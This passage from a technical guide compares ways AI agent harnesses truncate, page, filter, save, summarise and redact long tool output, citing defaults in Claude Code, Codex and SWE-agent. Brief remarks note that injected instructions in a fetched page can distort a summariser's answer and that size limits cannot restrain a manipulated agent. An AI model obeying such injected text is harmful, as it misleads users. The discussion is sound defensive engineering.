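The results don't establish whether there was a saving or an increase. The 95% confidence interval ran from a saving of about 19% to an increase of 6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from a saving of 20% to an increase of 53% for GPT-5.5. The comparison runs also took place on a different day, with more tasks running at once.

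More seriously, the lower limit may never have applied. Arjmandi's records kept only the first 2,000 characters of each tool result, so nobody can tell whether any output exceeded 30,000 bytes. If the outputs were about as long as those in Kumar's data, few would have. The first version of the paper still treated the test as evidence that the limit had no effect on cost, relying partly on a figure that came from an accounting error. The September revision withdrew that conclusion.

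Arjmandi recommends recording each output's original length and whether the harness cut it. Operators can also use this record to choose a limit. If the harness cuts one output in a thousand, a tighter limit will save little. If it cuts one in five and the agent keeps asking for the rest, the limit is too low or the tool returns too much.

### Ways to shorten output

Suppose the spreadsheet script prints a 3,000-line log. Line 4 is a warning that some amounts are stored as text, line 1,700 is a notice that the script skipped 412 orders with no region, and the last few lines contain the totals. The harness passes on at most 100 lines at a time.

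| Method | What the model receives | What it can miss |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Keep the start | Lines 1–100, with the warning | The skipped orders and the totals |
| Keep the end | Lines 2,901–3,000, with the totals | The warning and the skipped orders |
| Keep both | Lines 1–50 and 2,951–3,000, with the warning and the totals | The skipped orders |
| Paging | Lines 1–100, and more on request | Anything on a page it doesn't request |
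| Filtering | Lines that match a search, such as "skipped" | Any problem the search doesn't cover |
| Saving to a file | A short preview and the file's location | Anything it doesn't look up |
| Summarising | Another model's account of the log | Anything the summary omits or gets wrong |

**Truncation.** The best part of the output to keep depends on the tool. Vercel's *Tool Output Design*, a lesson in the web-hosting company's course on building agents, keeps the last 5,000 characters of a command's output because failed builds and tests usually print the error last. For search results, it keeps the first 50 matches and adds the total number found. Keeping the beginning and end suits many logs, but in the example the agent would report totals that leave out 412 orders, with no sign of a problem in the output it received.

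The harness should always tell the model when it has cut something. Vercel considers silent truncation worse than none, because the model then treats part of the output as the whole. The wording of the notice may also matter, based on Kumar's data. The two harnesses cut only 518 outputs (0.92% of the total), but these were spread over 367 of the 600 runs. In 468 cases the harness added guidance, such as advice to narrow the search, and the agent narrowed its search in the next action 76.9% of the time. When the harness only marked the cut, the agent did so 44.0% of the time.

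Only 50 cuts lacked guidance, and the messages weren't assigned at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The data also don't show whether the agents found the text that was cut. But a sentence of guidance adds very little to the output. For the example log, a good message would give the number of missing lines and include instructions for searching them or requesting a range.

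**Paging.** A paged tool returns one part of a result and lets the model request the others. Nothing is lost for good, and the agent can stop once it has its answer. Vercel's file reader returns 500 lines at a time, so reading a whole 2,000-line file takes four calls. Vercel says four short reads cost less than one long one, which is true only if the agent stops early. If it reads all four pages, the same 2,000 lines enter the context and the user pays for three more turns. Paging through 300,000 orders at 500 per call would take 600 calls.

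**Filtering inside the sandbox.** It is better to process large tables in the sandbox before returning anything to the model. In Anthropic's example, an agent fetches a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows, filters it with code and prints five, so the other rows never enter the context. The same approach helps when an agent moves data between services. Anthropic estimates that having the model itself copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another could add 50,000 tokens, and says that models are more likely to make copying mistakes with large documents.

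A tool's designer can build the filter into the tool. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends a tool that searches logs and returns the relevant lines with some context, instead of one that reads whole logs. It also suggests letting the model choose between short and detailed results. In its Slack example, the short form takes 72 tokens and the detailed form takes 206. The short form omits the identifiers needed to reply to a message, so a task that involves replying needs the detailed form.

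Filtering fails when the search is wrong, and a failed search can look like one that found no matches. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code's search tool before version 2.1.208 reported "No files found" when it couldn't process a search pattern, even if the text was there. An agent looking for uses of an old function could have concluded that there were none and deleted the function. The tool now returns an error that explains what was wrong with the pattern.

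**Saving the full result.** The harness can write a long output to a file and give the model the file's location and a short preview. The model can then search the file repeatedly without rerunning the command, which helps if the command took ten minutes. This requires extra calls and disk space, and it creates another copy of any secret in the output. The model also has to detect when the preview isn't enough.

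**Summarising.** A second model can read the output and pass on only what seems relevant. For most web pages in Claude Code, the main model asks a question and a separate model call answers it from the page. Anthropic warns that the answer can leave out anything the question didn't cover. In the spreadsheet task, the model might ask for a town's population and receive the right number, but not the page's note that it is provisional. Summarising reduces the amount of hostile text that reaches the main model, but the second model still reads all of it, so an injected instruction could distort the answer.

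Summarising also requires a model call. Kumar compared it with truncation across 20 combinations of settings, agents and models, assuming that both left the same amount of text. Truncation cost the same or less every time, by at most 0.17 percentage points. Summarising is therefore worthwhile only if it keeps more useful information. Kumar's only evidence on this comes from AgentDiet, which uses a model to shorten an agent's history. Agents completed 60% of tasks with its best summariser and 58% when the harness deleted the outputs.

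Filtering is clearly best for the spreadsheet task. The script should print the totals and any warnings together, in perhaps 20 lines, so that nothing has to be cut later.

### Applying the limit while the program runs

If a harness waits for a command to finish before shortening its output, this protects the context, but the harness can still run out of memory. The harness usually runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's memory limit doesn't cover the text it collects. A script that prints in an endless loop could use up the harness's memory before the harness cuts anything. Vercel's sample code receives the complete output from the sandbox and then keeps the last 5,000 characters, which is safe only if the sandbox has already limited the output.

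The harness should therefore count the output as it arrives. To keep both ends of a log within 10,000 characters, it can:

1. store the first 5,000 characters
2. put later text in a buffer that holds only the most recent 5,000, overwriting the oldest
3. count the characters it discards
4. join the two parts when the command ends, with a message giving that count

This takes the same small amount of memory whether the script prints 20,000 characters or 20 billion. The harness has to keep reading and discarding text after it reaches the limit. If it stops reading, the channel between the two programs fills up and the script hangs until it times out.

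Claude Code writes a command's output to a file as it arrives and kills the command if the output exceeds 5 GB. A loop that printed 100 MB a second would reach this limit in 50 seconds. The default two-minute timeout might not end the loop, because Claude Code normally moves a timed-out command to the background and lets it continue. 5 GB would fill the disk of many sandboxes, so their operators also need a disk quota.

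### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and SWE-agent

| Harness and tool | Default limit | What happens to longer output |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, successful command | About 30,000 characters | Claude gets a preview of the start and the location of a saved file, which holds up to 64 MiB |
| Claude Code, failed command | About 10,000 characters | Claude gets the start and end, with no saved file |
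| Claude Code, file reader | 25,000 tokens per call | Claude gets the first page and a notice, or an error if the file exceeds 256 KB |
| Codex, all tools | Depends on the model | Codex cuts it |
| SWE-agent, all tools | 100,000 characters, or about 25,000 tokens | SWE-agent cuts it |

OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for Codex showed a tool output limit of 10,000 tokens in an earlier edition and now shows 12,000. These sample values apply only if the user sets them.

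When a command with long output fails, Claude Code gives Claude only a third as much text as for a success and no file to search. This can be awkward when a long test run fails, because that is when a developer most needs the log. Claude Code takes the excerpt from the part of the output it reads back, which is 30,000 characters by default and 150,000 at most, so the excerpt can't include an error elsewhere in a longer log. Some commands also count as failures when nothing is wrong, such as `cmp` when it finds a difference between two files. An agent can avoid rerunning a slow test suite by sending its output to a file in the workspace on the first run.

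One limit rarely suits every tool. Since version 0.152.0, released on 1 September 2026, Codex lets users set a separate limit for each tool from a connected server, according to Vaughan. He recommends a low general limit, such as 15,000 tokens, with exceptions for tools that need more. For code search he suggests 60,000 to 100,000 tokens because incomplete results are of little use. However, an 80,000-token result followed by 100 turns would cost 880,000 token-equivalents. Several narrow searches, which Anthropic advises encouraging, will usually be cheaper.

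It also matters who can raise a limit. In Codex, the user sets it. According to Anthropic, the developer of a tool server can raise a tool's limit in Claude Code to as much as 500,000 characters. This helps tools that return a large database's structure, but it lets an outside developer decide how much text enters the context. Since version 2.1.296, Claude itself can also lift the file reader's limit by requesting a whole file in one call, up to the space left in the context window. These limits therefore save money in normal use but can't restrain a manipulated agent.

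### Redacting before cutting

The harness should redact output before shortening it, because a pattern that matches a whole secret may not match part of one. Suppose a service's keys consist of `key_` and 32 random characters, and the redactor searches for that pattern. If the limit falls 20 characters into the random part, the redactor misses the key and those 20 characters enter the context. Searching for the key's exact value would also miss it. If the harness keeps the end of the output instead, it may cut off the `key_` that identifies the rest.

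The harness should redact the complete result before dividing it into pages. Otherwise, a page break could split a 32-character key, leaving 20 characters on one page and 12 on the next. Neither part would match the redaction pattern, so the two pages together would expose the whole key, even though one part alone may be useless to a thief.

Codex processes results from connected tool servers in the right order. Vaughan reports that an optional hook receives the full result and can remove personal data before Codex applies the size limit. Using the hook to remove unneeded text may also bring the result under the limit. The hook handles only these results, so output from shell commands needs its own redaction.

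Redacting everything first can be slow. In the resume tests described earlier, Presidio took 37.6 milliseconds for about 523 characters. If the time grows in proportion to length, it would need about two seconds for 30,000 characters and 80 minutes for a 64 MiB file. Using patterns alone would take about 26 seconds for the same file.

If the harness will discard the rest anyway, it can redact a slightly longer piece than it plans to keep. To pass on the first 30,000 characters, for example, it could take 40,000, redact them and then cut where the original 30,000th character was. The extra text has to be longer than any secret the redactor looks for, and a private login key can run to several thousand characters. Placeholders are often shorter than the values they replace, so if the harness kept the first 30,000 characters of the redacted text instead, it could include part of a key that the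 redactor missed because the 40,000-character piece ended partway through it. The harness should also avoid cutting through a placeholder, because it couldn't later turn a partial one back into the real value.

Saved files need redaction as well. Anthropic's description of Claude Code's saved outputs doesn't mention redaction, so operators should assume that the files contain whatever the command printed. Redacting only what the agent later reads from a file isn't enough, because the agent may read it in pieces that split a key, and a script can use or send the unredacted contents without printing them.

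It is safer to redact the text before it reaches the file. The harness can do this in blocks, holding back the end of each block until the next one arrives so that it doesn't miss a secret split across two blocks. If someone needs the original, for example to investigate a fault, the harness can keep it outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read it, and delete it after a fixed time.
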